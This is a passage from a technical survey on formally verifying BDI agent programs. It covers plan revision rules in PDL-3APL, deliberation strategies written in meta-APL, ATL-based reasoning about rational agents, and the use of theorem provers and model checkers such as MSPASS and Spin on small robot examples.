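If a rule has no goal, as with the recharging rule r, the missing goal must count as never achieved. If it counted as trivially achieved, the robot would abandon the plan right after `moveR`.

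### The translation and two properties

The translation of a program R with planning goal rules rᵢ and revision rules pⱼ is:

tr(R) = ( ⋃ᵢ (δrᵢ; f(πᵢ)) ∪ ⋃ⱼ (δpⱼ; f(π′ⱼ)) )⁺

In each round, the agent either adopts a plan or revises one, and then goes through the new plan. If a step cannot run, BA8 takes it to the end of the round, where it can apply a revision rule. Alechina states a theorem that tr(R) describes exactly the paths that correspond to executions of the program. For the recharging robot:

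```
tr(R) = (  δr; ( (t(room2); charge) ∪ (t(¬room2); moveR; charge) )
         ∪ δp; slowR; charge  )⁺
```

Let φ₀ describe the robot in room 1 with a flat battery, no plan and x false. The obvious liveness property is:

φ₀ → ⟨tr(R)⟩Bbattery

PG1, CP2 and BA1 are enough to prove it, because `moveR` may succeed. The proof makes no use of the revision rule, and the formula would be just as true without it. A formula that does depend on the rule starts from the failure:

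x ∧ P(charge) ∧ Broom1 → ⟨tr(R)⟩Bbattery

Here PR1 installs the new plan, and BA1 covers `slowR` and `charge`. Without p, the formula is false.

For safety, [tr(R)]Bbattery is too strong. A round can end with `charge` unable to run, and the formula would require a charged battery even there, before the robot has had a chance to revise its plan. The same remedy works as for SimpleAPL. Let *norules* mean that no rule is applicable, now including revision rules. The property is then:

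φ₀ → [tr(R)](norules → Bbattery)

Its proof must cover every run, so BA3 replaces BA1:

1. At first only δr can run. PR2 rules out δp, since x is false. CP2 and CP5 then leave only the branch with `moveR`.
2. By BA3, `moveR` leaves the robot in room 1 or room 2.
3. In room 2, `charge` succeeds by BA1 and BA3. The battery is charged, and by PG2 and PR2 no rule is applicable.
4. In room 1, BA5 makes x true. PG2 rules out δr because the robot still has a plan, and PR1 permits δp. Since *norules* is false, the formula requires nothing yet.
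5. After δp, `slowR` reaches room 2 and `charge` succeeds, again by BA3, and no rule is applicable.

No run has more than two rounds, so the proof needs no induction. It would if the revision rule installed `moveR; charge` instead, because the robot could then fail any number of times. The property would still follow from the invariant that at the end of each round the battery is charged or the robot is in room 1 with a revision to make. But the robot might then try `moveR` forever, and the box formula would not cover that run. In the actual program, the reliable `slowR` guarantees that the robot recharges.

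### When no revision rule matches

If the programmer leaves out p and `moveR` has no effect, the robot is left with the plan `charge`, which it cannot execute. The operational semantics allows it to adopt a plan only when it has none, so no transition applies. The same result holds in the logic, because PG2 and PR2 prevent any rule from being applied and BA8 makes everything else a step without effect. The robot stays permanently in room 1 with a flat battery.

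Alechina and colleagues' *Reasoning about agent deliberation* uses a version of SimpleAPL that lets the agent drop the failed plan. The robot could then apply r again and retry `moveR`. In this respect, an agent that can revise its plans is less robust than one that cannot, unless the programmer foresees every failure.

The plan operator at least makes it possible to check this. The following formula means that whenever the robot has a plan it cannot continue, it can revise that plan:

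φ₀ → [tr(R)](x ∧ ¬Pε → ⟨δp⟩⊤)

It is derivable by PR1 because the only such plan is `charge`, and the robot is then in room 1. If a program has several revision rules, the union of their δ steps replaces δp.

Small changes to a program can make the formula false, because PR1 compares the left side of a rule with the *whole* remaining plan. Suppose the robot should go back to room 1 after charging, so the programmer changes the second branch of r to `moveR; charge; moveL`. If `moveR` has no effect, the remaining plan is `charge; moveL`, which rule p does not match. The robot is stuck, even though the programmer anticipated that `moveR` might fail. The program needs another rule with `charge; moveL` on the left.

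Doan and colleagues chose a more flexible form for Dribble, in which a rule matches the beginning of a plan and leaves the rest unchanged. If no transition applies, the agent repeats the same configuration forever, through a step called "stall". Their own example shows how easily this can happen. It is another robot with two rooms to clean, and the formula to check is AF(Bc1 ∧ Bc2), which means that on every run both rooms are clean at some point. The robot has plans for cleaning each room, which contain only moves and cleaning, and one revision rule:

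```
cB;π | r1 → mR; cB;π
```

Here `cB` charges the battery and `mR` moves right, so the rule sends the robot to the charger in room 2 first. But no plan in the printed program contains `cB`, so the rule never applies. The robot cleans one room, which flattens the battery, then goes to the other room and stalls. The formula is false. It becomes true with two rules for a cleaning step, `cR`, that cannot run:

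```
cR;π | r2 and not b → cB; cR;π
cR;π | r1 and not b → mR; cB; mL; cR;π
```

The return move `mL` in the second rule is essential. Without it, the robot would recharge in room 2 and clean that room again.

### Whether the set of possible plans is finite

One of the axioms of PDL-3APL lists every plan the agent might have:

Pε ∨ Pκ₁(π₁) ∨ Pκ₂(π₂) ∨ …

This is a formula only if the list is finite. The lecture includes the plans in the rules and their endings, which is slightly too few. For example, executing the first test of `while φ do {a}` gives `a; while φ do {a}`, which may not occur in any rule. Adding such plans keeps the list finite, because execution of a plan without abstract steps can reach only finitely many points, each with one remaining plan.

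Abstract plans are a greater problem. Suppose a robot tidies a room by picking something up, tidying the rest, and then putting the thing away:

```
tidy <- -tidied | {pick_up; tidy; put_away}
```

Another rule ends the recursion once the room is tidy. If each use of the rule replaces only the word `tidy`, the plan develops like this:

```
tidy
pick_up; tidy; put_away
tidy; put_away
pick_up; tidy; put_away; put_away
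tidy; put_away; put_away
```

After n rounds, n copies of `put_away` remain to be executed. If `pick_up` can leave the room untidy any number of times, there is no longest plan, and the list in the axiom becomes infinite.

The lecture is inconsistent about whether this can happen. In its operational semantics, the agent keeps the steps that follow an abstract plan, as with a procedure call. But under PR1 and the conditions on models, the right side of the rule replaces the entire plan. The translation fits only this second version. After δp it runs the rule's right side, and if `put_away` still has to be executed afterwards, no new round can begin, because PG2 requires an empty plan base and PR2 requires x. The theorem about tr(R) can therefore hold only if rules replace whole plans, or if abstract plans occur only as last steps, where the two versions agree.

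| Steps behind an abstract plan | Possible plans | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| replaced, as in PR1 | finitely many | the programmer needs a rule for every continuation |
| kept, as in a procedure call | infinitely many for some recursive rules | the axiom that lists the plans is no longer a formula |
| kept, up to a maximum plan length | finitely many | the agent may stall where an unlimited agent would continue |

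Under PR1, the tidying robot gets stuck at its second `tidy`, because the plan is then `tidy; put_away` and the rule's left side is only `tidy`. Doan and colleagues set a maximum plan length for Dribble and say their axiomatisation needs it. A proof then applies to the agent with this limit. Extending it to an agent without the limit would require showing that the agent's plans never exceed that length.

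Keeping the remaining steps is safe if no abstract plan can lead back to itself, or if one does so only as the last step of its own expansion. For instance, with `{pick_up; tidy}` on the right, the plan never grows. A programmer could check this condition before using the logic.

### One plan, and only the rules in the program

PDL-3APL covers only the non-interleaved strategy, so it cannot compare strategies as the SimpleAPL logic does. Alechina thinks the most interesting logical challenge in the area is a logic of commitment to a *set* of plans. It is easy to see what an agent committed to a set of simple plans can do. If the plans are a;b;c and d;e;f, its next action is a or d. She describes the answer for plans with tests and loops as more complicated but still well defined.

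Revision would require a separate flag for each plan, like the fail flags of SimpleAPL, instead of the single flag x, because one plan might be unable to continue while another can. BA8 would have to skip only the steps of the failed plan. The deliberation strategy would also have to specify whether to revise a failed plan or wait. Waiting could be better, since a second plan might take the robot to room 2 for a different purpose and so make `charge` executable.

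The guarantee is also limited to the revision rules in the program. Each rule has its own instances of PR1 and PR2 and its own branch in tr(R), so adding one changes the formula that a developer has to prove. A new rule can also give the agent runs that an earlier proof did not cover. For the recharging robot, suppose someone adds a second rule for the same failure:

```
charge <- room1 | {while room1 do {room1?}}
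```

The robot may now respond to a failed `moveR` by checking forever that it is in room 1. The safety formula about *norules* remains true because this run never finishes, but the robot is no longer certain to recharge. If an agent could generate new plans while running, as a planner does, neither the list of plans nor the translation would be available in advance.

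## Strategies and plan libraries that are not fixed in advance

The proofs so far assume a fixed set of rules and a fixed deliberation strategy. In the SimpleAPL logic, adding a rule means proving the property again, and a new strategy also needs its own soundness, completeness and correspondence theorems.

Some agents fit neither case because their programs contain the strategy, their developers have not yet chosen one, or they receive new plans after verification.

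### Plans about plans in PRS

In PRS, programmers control deliberation with metalevel plans. These have the same form as other plans, but their conditions and steps concern the agent's own beliefs, goals and intentions. Georgeff and Ingrand (1989), in *Decision-Making in an Embedded Reasoning System*, describe metalevel plans that choose among applicable plans, suspend an intention until some condition holds, or reorder the intentions. They used PRS to handle malfunctions in the propulsion system that controlled the space shuttle's attitude.

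Ingrand and Georgeff (1990), in *Managing Deliberation and Reasoning in Real-Time AI Systems*, explain how the interpreter brings these plans in:

1. It lists the applicable plans and stores the list as a new belief.
2. If this belief makes any metalevel plans applicable, it replaces the list with a list of those. It repeats this until nothing new becomes applicable.
3. It adopts a random plan from the last non-empty list, then executes a step of some intention.

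For the breakfast agent, the first list contains the work plan and the breakfast plan. A programmer could add a metalevel plan that applies when both are on the list and adopts the breakfast plan. The second list would then contain only this metalevel plan, so the interpreter would adopt it. Without the metalevel plan, PRS would pick the work plan or the breakfast plan at random.

The result is the same priority that A11′ and A12′ express, but it is now part of the program. The logic would need axioms for beliefs about applicable plans and for steps that change the agent's intentions, and it would have to allow for time passing during deliberation. New events can interrupt a metalevel plan, which lets the agent notice them promptly, but a list of applicable plans may be out of date by the time the agent acts on it.

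### The whole strategy as program text

*Meta-APL* (Doan, 2013) presents a language in which the programmer writes the entire strategy as rules. In each cycle, a meta-APL agent updates its state from its sensors and messages, then applies a series of rule sets in order, then executes the next step of every plan marked `scheduled`. *Object rules* generate candidate plans, much as planning goal rules do, and *meta-rules* determine what happens to them.

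| Part of the agent | Can meta-rules read it? | Can they change it? |
|---|---|---|
| beliefs, goals and events | yes | yes |
| remaining steps of a plan | yes | yes |
| flags `intended`, `scheduled`, `stepped`, `failed` | yes | yes |
| number of the current cycle | yes | no |
| the rules and the three phases | no | no |

Leask and Logan, in *Programming Deliberation Strategies in Meta-APL*, write the standard strategies in this language. Two meta-rules are enough for (as):

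```
justification(i,j), not intended-plan(j,_),
cycle(c), not selected-plan(_,c)
    → add-intention(i), add-atom(_, selected-plan(i,c))

executable-intention(i), not scheduled(_)
    → schedule(i)
```

The first rule adopts plan i if its reason j, such as a goal, has no adopted plan yet and the agent has adopted nothing else in this cycle. The second schedules one plan, provided that no plan is scheduled already. Changing `scheduled(_)` to `scheduled(i)` turns (as) into (am), because the rule then applies once to every plan. (The printed first rule puts both conditions inside a single negation, although the explanation beside it requires each to be false.)

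A strategy written as a program can have bugs like any other program. Leask and Logan also give a round-robin strategy, which should always execute the plan that has waited longest. Their rule selects a plan only if the agent has records of when it last executed that plan and at least one other. But the agent creates a record only when it executes a plan, so there is never a first record and the agent never does anything. To repair this, the agent should create a record when it adopts a plan, and select a plan if no other has an earlier record.

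In principle, one could axiomatise the three-phase cycle once and put the strategy in the program translation, as Alechina and colleagues did in 2007. A new strategy would then need a new proof of the property but no new completeness theorem. The flags `intended`, `stepped` and `failed` already resemble start, step and fail. However, meta-APL has variables and no limit on the number of plans, so propositional logic is not enough. One would also have to prove that the second phase ends, which is a new requirement. The agent repeats each rule set until no rule in it applies, so a meta-rule that keeps creating new matches for itself would prevent the agent from ever acting.

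### Deferring plans that interfere

Leask and Logan use meta-APL to implement an *adaptive* strategy that interleaves plans only when they do not conflict. The programmer declares the effect of each external action and which effects are incompatible, such as moving left and moving right. In each cycle, the agent schedules every plan whose next step conflicts with no other plan's next step. Among conflicting plans, it schedules the one with the lowest identifier, so that at least one can proceed.

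(The printed rules do not do this. The definition of a conflict compares the effect of a step with itself, and a misplaced negation lets the first rule schedule every plan. With three plans that all conflict, the second rule would schedule two of them.)

Looking one step ahead is not enough for the breakfast agent. Meta-APL plans have no `if`, so the test for rain becomes a condition of the object rule, and the work plan is "take the umbrella; walk to work". Suppose the agent adopts this plan first and takes its umbrella in the same cycle. In the next cycle it adopts the breakfast plan, and the next steps of its two plans are to walk and to eat. "At work and not at home" is compatible with "has had breakfast", so the agent schedules both steps. If it executes the walk first, it can no longer eat.

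(The same happens under (am), which guaranteed breakfast in SimpleAPL. A faithful translation would keep the test as a step of its own, `?raining`, at the start of the plan.)

Leask and Logan sketch an extension that also compares the effects of each plan with the preconditions of the other. It detects the conflict here, because walking removes `home` and eating requires it, but the agent then schedules the plan with the lowest identifier. If older plans have lower identifiers, that is the work plan, and the agent still misses breakfast. Leask and Logan acknowledge that their approach cannot guarantee success when one plan destroys a precondition that nothing can restore. A better rule would first schedule the plan that leaves the other's preconditions intact, which in this case is eating.

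The adaptive strategy is therefore a heuristic, and a developer still has to prove the property for each program. The proof also depends on the declared effects being correct.

### What the translations of Jason and 3APL establish

Doan translates Jason and 3APL programs, and the strategies in the two languages' formal semantics, into meta-APL. Jason plans and 3APL planning goal rules become object rules. Plan revision rules become meta-rules that replace the remaining steps of a plan.

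Doan proves that each program is *weakly bisimilar* to its translation. This means that each can match every observable step of the other, perhaps with internal steps in between, and that the states they reach match in the same way. Doan first matches whole deliberation cycles, then derives the weak bisimulation from that result.

The theorem covers every program in the two source languages, so a property proved for a program's translation also holds for the original, provided the property concerns observable behaviour and does not depend on the number of internal steps. Doan, Yuan and colleagues use this theorem in *Verifying heterogeneous multi-agent programs* to verify systems whose agents are written in different languages. They translate all the agents into meta-APL and check the translation with Maude, a term-rewriting system.

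Bisimilarity shows only that the original program and its translation succeed or fail together, not that the agent reaches its goals. It holds only for the strategies that Doan translated. If a developer edits the meta-rules, results about the original program no longer apply, and the new agent needs its own proof.

### When some way of choosing succeeds

A developer who has not chosen a deliberation strategy may first want to know whether any such strategy can succeed with the agent's plans. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (Yadav and Sardina, 2012) proposes a logic for this, BDI-ATLES. It extends alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), in which ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the agents in group A can choose their actions so that φ holds whatever the other agents do. In ATL, a way of choosing actions is called a strategy. This section uses the term *game strategy* instead, to avoid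 confusion with deliberation strategies.

BDI-ATLES adds a plan library and a set of goals for some agents. These agents may use only *rational* game strategies, in which every action comes from a plan applicable to an unachieved goal. They may do nothing only if no plan is applicable.

The main example is a game with locations A, B and C in a row. The gold is at C, the depot is at B, and the player starts at B with an opponent at A. With plans for moving, collecting and depositing, the player can go to C, pick up the gold, return and drop it at the depot. Without the plans for collecting, the opponent may win. (A plan must have a goal that implies one of the player's goals. The printed plans aim only at part of the winning condition, so they would need the whole condition as their goal.)

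Plans in BDI-ATLES consist of single actions. The breakfast program can be written in this form, with the condition on the left and the goal on the right:

```
home                              [eat_breakfast]  breakfast
home and raining and no umbrella  [take_umbrella]  work
home and umbrella                 [walk_work]      work
```

Let a be the agent and *done* mean that it has had breakfast and is at work. As before, F means "at some point".

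| Formula | Meaning | True? |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F *done* | some rational way of choosing leads to *done* | yes, if the agent eats first |
| ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F *done* | every rational way of choosing leads to *done* | no, since it may leave first |

In the second formula the group is empty, so no choices are made in favour of *done*, and the formula must hold for all rational behaviour of the agent. The guarantee therefore applies to any interpreter that makes only rational choices. The first formula, like a PDL diamond formula, is mainly useful to a developer who controls the choices and can build the successful ones into the strategy, then prove the second kind of formula for the result. For example, in Yadav and Sardina's version with priorities among goals, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F *done* is true if breakfast comes first.

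These formulas differ from the diamond and box formulas of PDL in two ways. They cover endless runs, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F *done* is false if the agent might wait forever. And when there are other agents, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ requires agent a to have choices that ensure φ whatever the others are permitted to do, while a diamond formula requires only one successful run.

Under Yadav and Sardina's definition of rationality, giving the agents in the group more plans or goals can reduce what they can achieve, although they state otherwise. For example, an agent that wants to be at work but has no plans must do nothing, so it can stay at home forever. Once it has a plan for walking to work, it must follow that plan and can no longer stay at home. Their claim becomes true if doing nothing always counts as rational. Then a result of the form ⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ still holds when a gets more plans, but a result of the form ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩φ needs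 a new proof, because the added plans allow new behaviour.

Checking these formulas takes time exponential in the number of agents and goals, because the algorithm must track which goals each agent has yet to achieve. The restriction to single-action plans is a more serious problem for comparing deliberation strategies. With no partly executed plans to interleave, (ni) and (i) are the same. Yadav and Sardina leave longer plans for future work.

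### Intention as action and time

BDI-ATLES describes what an agent could do with its plans, while Agent Dynamic Logic (ADL) describes the program an agent is executing. ADL combines PDL with the temporal operators of CTL. It covers PRS-style agents whose programs are regular expressions, built from actions by sequence, choice and iteration. The formula *do*(π) is true if the agent is executing π or a program bisimilar to it.

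ADL treats every action as an attempt. An agent that plans to take its umbrella and walk to work executes a program with branches for failure, such as "try to take the umbrella; if that works, try to walk; otherwise stop". The intended paths are those on which the attempts succeed, and ADL defines the agent's intentions by the programs the agent successfully executes along those paths. ADL thus reduces intention to action and time, whereas PDL-3APL has a separate operator for the agent's plan.

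Replacing a program with a bisimilar one leaves every *do* formula unchanged, so existing proofs still apply. Other changes require a new theory of the agent. ADL's completeness theorem covers only finite theories that represent the agent's plans explicitly, so it does not apply to plans that nobody has written yet.

### Replacing a step that no longer works

A robot may need plans that were not fixed in advance when a part breaks or something blocks its route. *Plan Library Reconfigurability in BDI Agents* (Cardoso, Dennis and Fisher) extends the agent language Gwendolen so that an agent can repair its plan library. Each action has a declared precondition and postcondition. When a monitor finds that an action no longer works, the agent looks up every plan that contains the action and calls a planner to find a substitute for it.

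Their example is a Mars rover that can no longer drive directly from waypoint 1 to waypoint 2. The planner finds a route through waypoint 3, and the agent inserts it into all three of its mission plans. One of these plans already began by driving from waypoint 3 to waypoint 1. It still works with the new route, but it is wasteful because the rover now goes from 3 to 1, back to 3 and then to 2.

(In the published algorithm, the planner aims for the postcondition of the whole plan, although its answer replaces only one action. It could therefore return steps that complete the mission, after which the rover would still try to execute the rest of the old plan. The target should be a state in which the remaining steps can run, which here means being at waypoint 2.)

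Cardoso and colleagues require a replacement to be valid, meaning that if the plan's precondition holds at the start, every step can run and the plan's postcondition holds at the end. They define this for an environment that only the plan changes, with no other plan running in between. In PDL, for a new plan π′:

pre → ⟨[π′]⟩post

Under (ni), a developer can prove a property of the whole agent using only what each plan requires and achieves. Replacing a plan with π′ then requires only one new proof, of the formula above, as long as π′ also preserves everything else that the original proof relied on. This condition matters because a plan's stated postcondition may leave out some of its effects. For example, the postcondition of a plan for transmitting data may omit the rover's final position, which the next plan may depend on.

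When plans interleave, replacing a plan with another valid one can stop the agent from achieving all its goals. Suppose the breakfast agent loses its umbrella, and a planner shortens the work plan to `walk_work`. The new plan is valid because it still takes the agent from home to work. But under (am), an agent that applies r1 first leaves in the first round, before it has adopted the breakfast plan. The formula [ξ(Λ)](norules → Bbreakfast ∧ Bwork) was derivable for the old program but is false for the new one, so the developer has to check the whole program again.

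Cardoso and colleagues suggest that the rover could run Gwendolen's model checker on the changed plans at night, when it has to stay still to save energy. Their experiment covers only the plan replacement.

### Generating a plan for every state of belief

*Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (Léveillé, 2025) generates the entire plan library before the agent runs. The developer supplies a model of the environment and an ATL formula for the goal. A model checker looks for a game strategy that makes the formula true, and Léveillé's tool, ATLantis, turns that strategy into an AgentSpeak plan.

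In the test game, two agents on a grid of four rows and three columns must meet at a treasure and mine it together. ATLantis generates a plan for everything an agent might believe about the two positions. There are 15 non-empty sets of rows and 7 non-empty sets of columns, so an agent can have 15 × 7 = 105 possible beliefs about each position and 105² = 11,025 about both. ATLantis produced the results for this game in just under five minutes.

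It would be natural to assume that these plans are correct because a model checker produced them, but there are several gaps:

- **Missing information.** An agent can follow a game strategy only if it prescribes the same action in all states the agent cannot tell apart. For this game, Léveillé turned off the search for such strategies to save time.
- **Guesses.** If the tool finds no game strategy for a range of possible positions, it reuses one for a specific position within the range, which may be the wrong one.
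- **Switching.** Each plan starts by dropping all others, and the agent selects a new plan whenever its beliefs change. It may therefore execute only the first action of each plan.

Switching can undo the guarantee even if every plan would succeed when carried out in full. If there are two good routes to the treasure, one plan may send the agent towards the first, and the next plan may send it back towards the second. In Léveillé's demonstration, one agent selects a plan that makes it walk into the edge of the grid and stay where it is. The agents still reach the treasure, but one successful run does not show that they always do. Proving that would require verifying the complete library together with the rule for switching plans. The result would also hold only if the model of the environment were deterministic and correct.

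The SimpleAPL logic has no step that drops other plans. One could add such a step by making failⱼ true for every other plan j, so that A3 skips their remaining steps. This would require adding a new axiom and extending the correspondence theorems.

### Plans that change course while they run

Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, the full version of a 2020 conference abstract, keep the plan library fixed but let events add steps to a plan during execution. In their model, a plan for a goal can contain reactive rules, which apply only while the agent is pursuing that goal. This changes the deliberation cycle:

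1. The agent first checks whether it has achieved the goal of any plan under way. If so, it drops that plan and all plans for its subgoals.
2. When a belief changes, the agent offers the event to every intention. If an intention has an applicable reactive rule, the rule's steps go in front of the remaining steps of the current plan.
3. The agent then selects an intention and executes its next action.

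Bordini and colleagues added this to two agent languages, Jason and ASTRA. In a benchmark where one agent invites bids from others, both extended versions were faster than the originals. They report no verification results.

Their change brings back a difficulty from plan revision, because the plan itself no longer contains the steps between two of its actions. As in the Dribble example, a rule that sends a robot to another room to recharge must also bring it back before the plan continues. A new problem is that if two plans contain the same recharging rule, both react, and the second `moveR` may fail because the robot has already moved.

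A PDL translation would have to allow for a reaction after every step. Since the events come from the agent's sensors, the models would also need to include the environment. The existing axioms and correspondence theorems cover neither, so the axioms and theorems would have to be extended before anyone could prove a property of such an agent.

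## Theorem provers and model checkers for agent programs

One can prove by hand that the breakfast agent eats before it leaves, but a developer needs software to verify such properties for a program with dozens of rules. A theorem prover tries to derive the property from axioms, while a model checker searches the program's reachable states for a violation.

### How hard the problem is

The logics for SimpleAPL are decidable, but Alechina and colleagues give a worst-case time that is triple exponential in the size of the program. PDL contributes one exponential, the interleaving operator ∥ a second, and the number of axioms a third.

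The axioms are numerous because of φ, the frame condition in axioms such as A6. It stands for anything that an action leaves unchanged, so A6 is a pattern with infinitely many instances, and a prover needs a finite list. The simplest way to generate one is to write an instance for every complete description of the agent's state. Alechina and colleagues count these for the vacuum cleaner. Its state consists of six yes-or-no facts: which room it is in, whether each room is clean, whether the battery is charged, and whether it has each of its two goals. That makes 2⁶ = 64 descriptions, and so 64 instances for every action. Each further fact doubles the number. (Only 36 of the 64 descriptions are possible, because the robot cannot have a goal that it believes it has achieved.)

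A much shorter list would do. For each precondition of an action α, and each belief or goal literal ℓ that the action then leaves unchanged, it is enough to write:

precⱼ(α) ∧ ℓ → [α]ℓ

For example, if the robot believes room 2 is dirty and sucks in room 1, it still believes room 2 is dirty afterwards. A box formula about a conjunction is equivalent to a conjunction of box formulas, so these small axioms together imply the large ones. The robot's program has seven belief and goal atoms, which gives at most 14 small axioms for each precondition. Alechina and colleagues mention that research on the situation calculus, another logic of action, offers more efficient frame conditions, but they do not develop this idea.

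Interleaving takes a lot of computation to verify because the number of possible orders grows quickly. Two plans of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. A decision procedure can avoid listing the orders by using an automaton that records the agent's position in every plan, but ten plans with three positions each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of positions. PDL's decision procedure takes time exponential in the size of this automaton, so the total time is doubly exponential.

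The length of ξ(Λ) is not a further problem if one replaces the printed union over 2ⁿ − 1 sets of rules with its linear form:

```
(δr₁; f(π₁); e₁)*  ∥  (δr₂; f(π₂); e₂)*  ∥  …  ∥  (δrₙ; f(πₙ); eₙ)*
```

Alechina and colleagues get a triply exponential bound by applying a doubly exponential procedure to exponentially many axioms. This bound is too high, because the axioms contain no ∥. Only ξ(Λ) needs the large automaton, so the size of the axioms is added to the automaton's size instead of compounding the exponentials. The total input is then singly exponential in the size of the program, and PDL's procedure runs in time doubly exponential in the size of the program.

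The usual verification question takes even less computation to answer. If the initial description φ₀ fixes every belief, goal and flag, then each atomic program has at most one result in each state. When ψ concerns only beliefs, goals and flags, we can check [ξ(Λ)]ψ by searching the combinations of state and plan positions that the agent can reach, which is essentially model checking. There are at most exponentially many combinations, and the search needs to visit each only once.

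### The cleaning robot in a theorem prover

The 2010 chapter on theorem proving contains the one experiment that Alechina and colleagues report in detail. The vacuum cleaner starts in room 1 with a charged battery and wants both rooms clean. It follows the non-interleaved strategy, and one round of its program translates as:

```
vac =   (Gclean1 ∧ Bbattery)?; ((Broom1?; suck) ∪ (¬Broom1?; moveL; suck))
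      ∪ (Gclean2 ∧ Bbattery)?; ((Broom2?; suck) ∪ (¬Broom2?; moveR; suck))
      ∪ (¬Bbattery)?; ((Broom2?; charge) ∪ (¬Broom2?; moveR; charge))
```

Two theorem provers were used to verify the agent programs, MSPASS and PDL-TABLEAU. MSPASS translates modal formulas into first-order logic, where ⟨moveR⟩A becomes "there is a state that `moveR` leads to and where A holds". First-order logic cannot express "after any finite number of steps", which iteration requires, so MSPASS was used only for formulas without iteration. PDL-TABLEAU, by Renate Schmidt, also handles iteration.

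| Property | Formula | Prover |
|---|---|---|
| the robot can clean both rooms in three rounds | φ₀ → ⟨vac³⟩(Bclean1 ∧ Bclean2) | MSPASS |
| every three-round run cleans both rooms | φ₀ → [vac³](Bclean1 ∧ Bclean2) | MSPASS |
| one round preserves "clean, or still a goal" | Bclean1 ∨ Gclean1 → [vac](Bclean1 ∨ Gclean1) | MSPASS |
| the robot never gives up on room 1 | Gclean1 → [vac⁺](Bclean1 ∨ Gclean1) | PDL-TABLEAU |

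The last property is a form of *blind commitment*, where an agent keeps a goal until it believes it has achieved that goal. The third formula is a lemma for this property, because if one round preserves the condition, then by induction any number of rounds does.

Alechina and colleagues describe checking the first property through the MSPASS web interface as "virtually instantaneous". They don't give the time in seconds, or any times for the other properties.

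They wrote the encodings by hand. The one for the first property contains only four frame axioms, for exactly the four actions of one successful run:

1. The robot sucks in room 1.
2. It moves right.
3. It charges its battery.
4. It sucks in room 2.

This is enough for a diamond formula, which needs only one run. The box formula must also cover the run in which the robot cleans room 2 first. That run has five actions, and the first run executes none of them in the same state. The proof therefore needs nine frame axioms of this kind, as well as the fact that the robot is never in both rooms at once. Whoever writes the encoding has to work out the possible runs beforehand, which is much of the work of the proof.

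Leaving out a frame axiom is safe because the prover may fail to find a proof but cannot prove anything false. A wrong axiom is more dangerous. In the chapter's program listing, `charge` requires only a flat battery, but the encoding of the lemma allows charging only in room 2. The difference is harmless here because the recharging plan always takes the robot to room 2 first, but it could matter for another plan.

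A contradiction among the axioms is worse. Because the printed A26 and A27 contradict each other in the breakfast agent's initial state, every formula of the form φ₀ → ψ follows from them. A prover given these axioms would confirm both that the agent always eats breakfast and that it never does. Developers can guard against this by first trying to derive φ₀ → ⊥ with the prover; the attempt should fail.

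The experiment does not cover interleaved plans. Verifying them would require either adapting a PDL prover to accept ∥ or first removing ∥ from the formula. In the 2011 paper, Alechina and colleagues say that software can generate the version without ∥ and that PDL-TABLEAU could then verify the breakfast program under each strategy, but they report no such run. The comparison of the four strategies therefore uses hand derivations.

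Other provers give the user more freedom but require more work. Shapiro and colleagues built CASLve, a verification environment for ConGolog agents, on the higher-order prover PVS. They used CASLve to prove, for example, that programs with bounded loops terminate. According to Alechina and colleagues, the user has to guide it with proof strategies.

### Why they chose a theorem prover

In the chapter, Alechina and colleagues chose theorem proving because they knew of no model checker for PDL, while provers for it were readily available. In the 2011 paper, they add that axioms suit declarative agent programs and make it easier to understand how deliberation strategies differ.

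They also recognise that the two methods are similar in the automated version of their approach. That version has a frame axiom for every complete state description, so the list of axioms has one entry for each entry in the robot's transition table. The prover then does much the same work as a model checker, but without algorithms designed for searching such tables.

In her 2012 lecture, Alechina calls theorem proving a more complex problem than model checking, but says that it handles first-order properties and infinite domains more easily. Model checkers have trouble with these, and with unlimited numbers of possible inputs and events. SimpleAPL has a fixed, finite list of atoms, so its logic does not benefit from this advantage of theorem proving.

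### What a model checker does

To check that every run has a property, a model checker typically looks for a run that satisfies the property's negation. If it finds one, it reports the run as a counterexample. If it searches every reachable state without finding one, the property holds.

The breakfast program is small enough to do this by hand. The work plan has five stages: not adopted, adopted, rain checked, umbrella taken, and agent at work. The breakfast plan has three: not adopted, adopted, and breakfast eaten. This makes 15 combinations, each corresponding to one configuration.

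| Strategy | Reachable configurations | Can the agent finish without breakfast? |
|---|---|---|
| (i) | 15 | yes |
| (ni) | 11 | yes |
| (as) | 13 | yes |
| (am) | 11 | no |

For (as) and (am), a model checker would store somewhat more states than this, because it also has to record where the agent is in its deliberation cycle. The search settles the question for (am) without axioms or frame conditions. It also covers endless runs, if the program has any, and configurations with plans under way, neither of which the formulas about ξ(Λ) cover.

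### From AgentSpeak to Spin and Java

In *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, Bordini, Fisher and colleagues translate agents written in AgentSpeak into the input of existing model checkers. One translation produces Promela, the modelling language of Spin, and the other produces Java for Java PathFinder (JPF), which explores the possible executions of compiled Java code.

Spin needs a finite model, so Bordini and colleagues define AgentSpeak(F), a restricted version of AgentSpeak. The user sets nine limits, including the maximum number of beliefs, pending events and adopted plans. If an agent exceeds the limit on plans, the verification stops with an error. The Java version does not need most of these limits, but the user must still keep the data small enough to search.

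The Promela model contains an interpreter for each agent. In every cycle, the agent:

1. reads a message;
2. updates its beliefs from what it perceives;
3. selects an event and adopts the first applicable plan for it;
4. executes one step of one plan.

Spin treats each of the four parts as indivisible and tries every order in which several agents might carry them out. The user writes a separate Promela process for the environment, so agents can sense it, which SimpleAPL agents cannot do.

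Developers state properties in LTL with added operators for beliefs, desires and intentions. As in the SimpleAPL logic, these operators are evaluated by looking up the agent's data. An agent intends p if p is the goal of one of its adopted plans, even if that plan is suspended. It desires p if it intends p, or if p is a new goal it hasn't chosen a plan for yet.

The case study has two robots on a grid of five by five squares. Robot r1 looks for pieces of garbage and carries them to r2, which stands at an incinerator and burns them. The positions of the garbage vary between runs, and r1 may need up to three attempts to pick up a piece. Bordini and colleagues checked six properties, of which five were true. For one of the true properties, they report what each checker needed:

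| | Spin | JPF |
|---|---|---|
| States | 333,413 | 236,946 |
| Memory | 210.51 MB | 366.68 MB |
| Time | 65.78 seconds | 18 hours 49 minutes |

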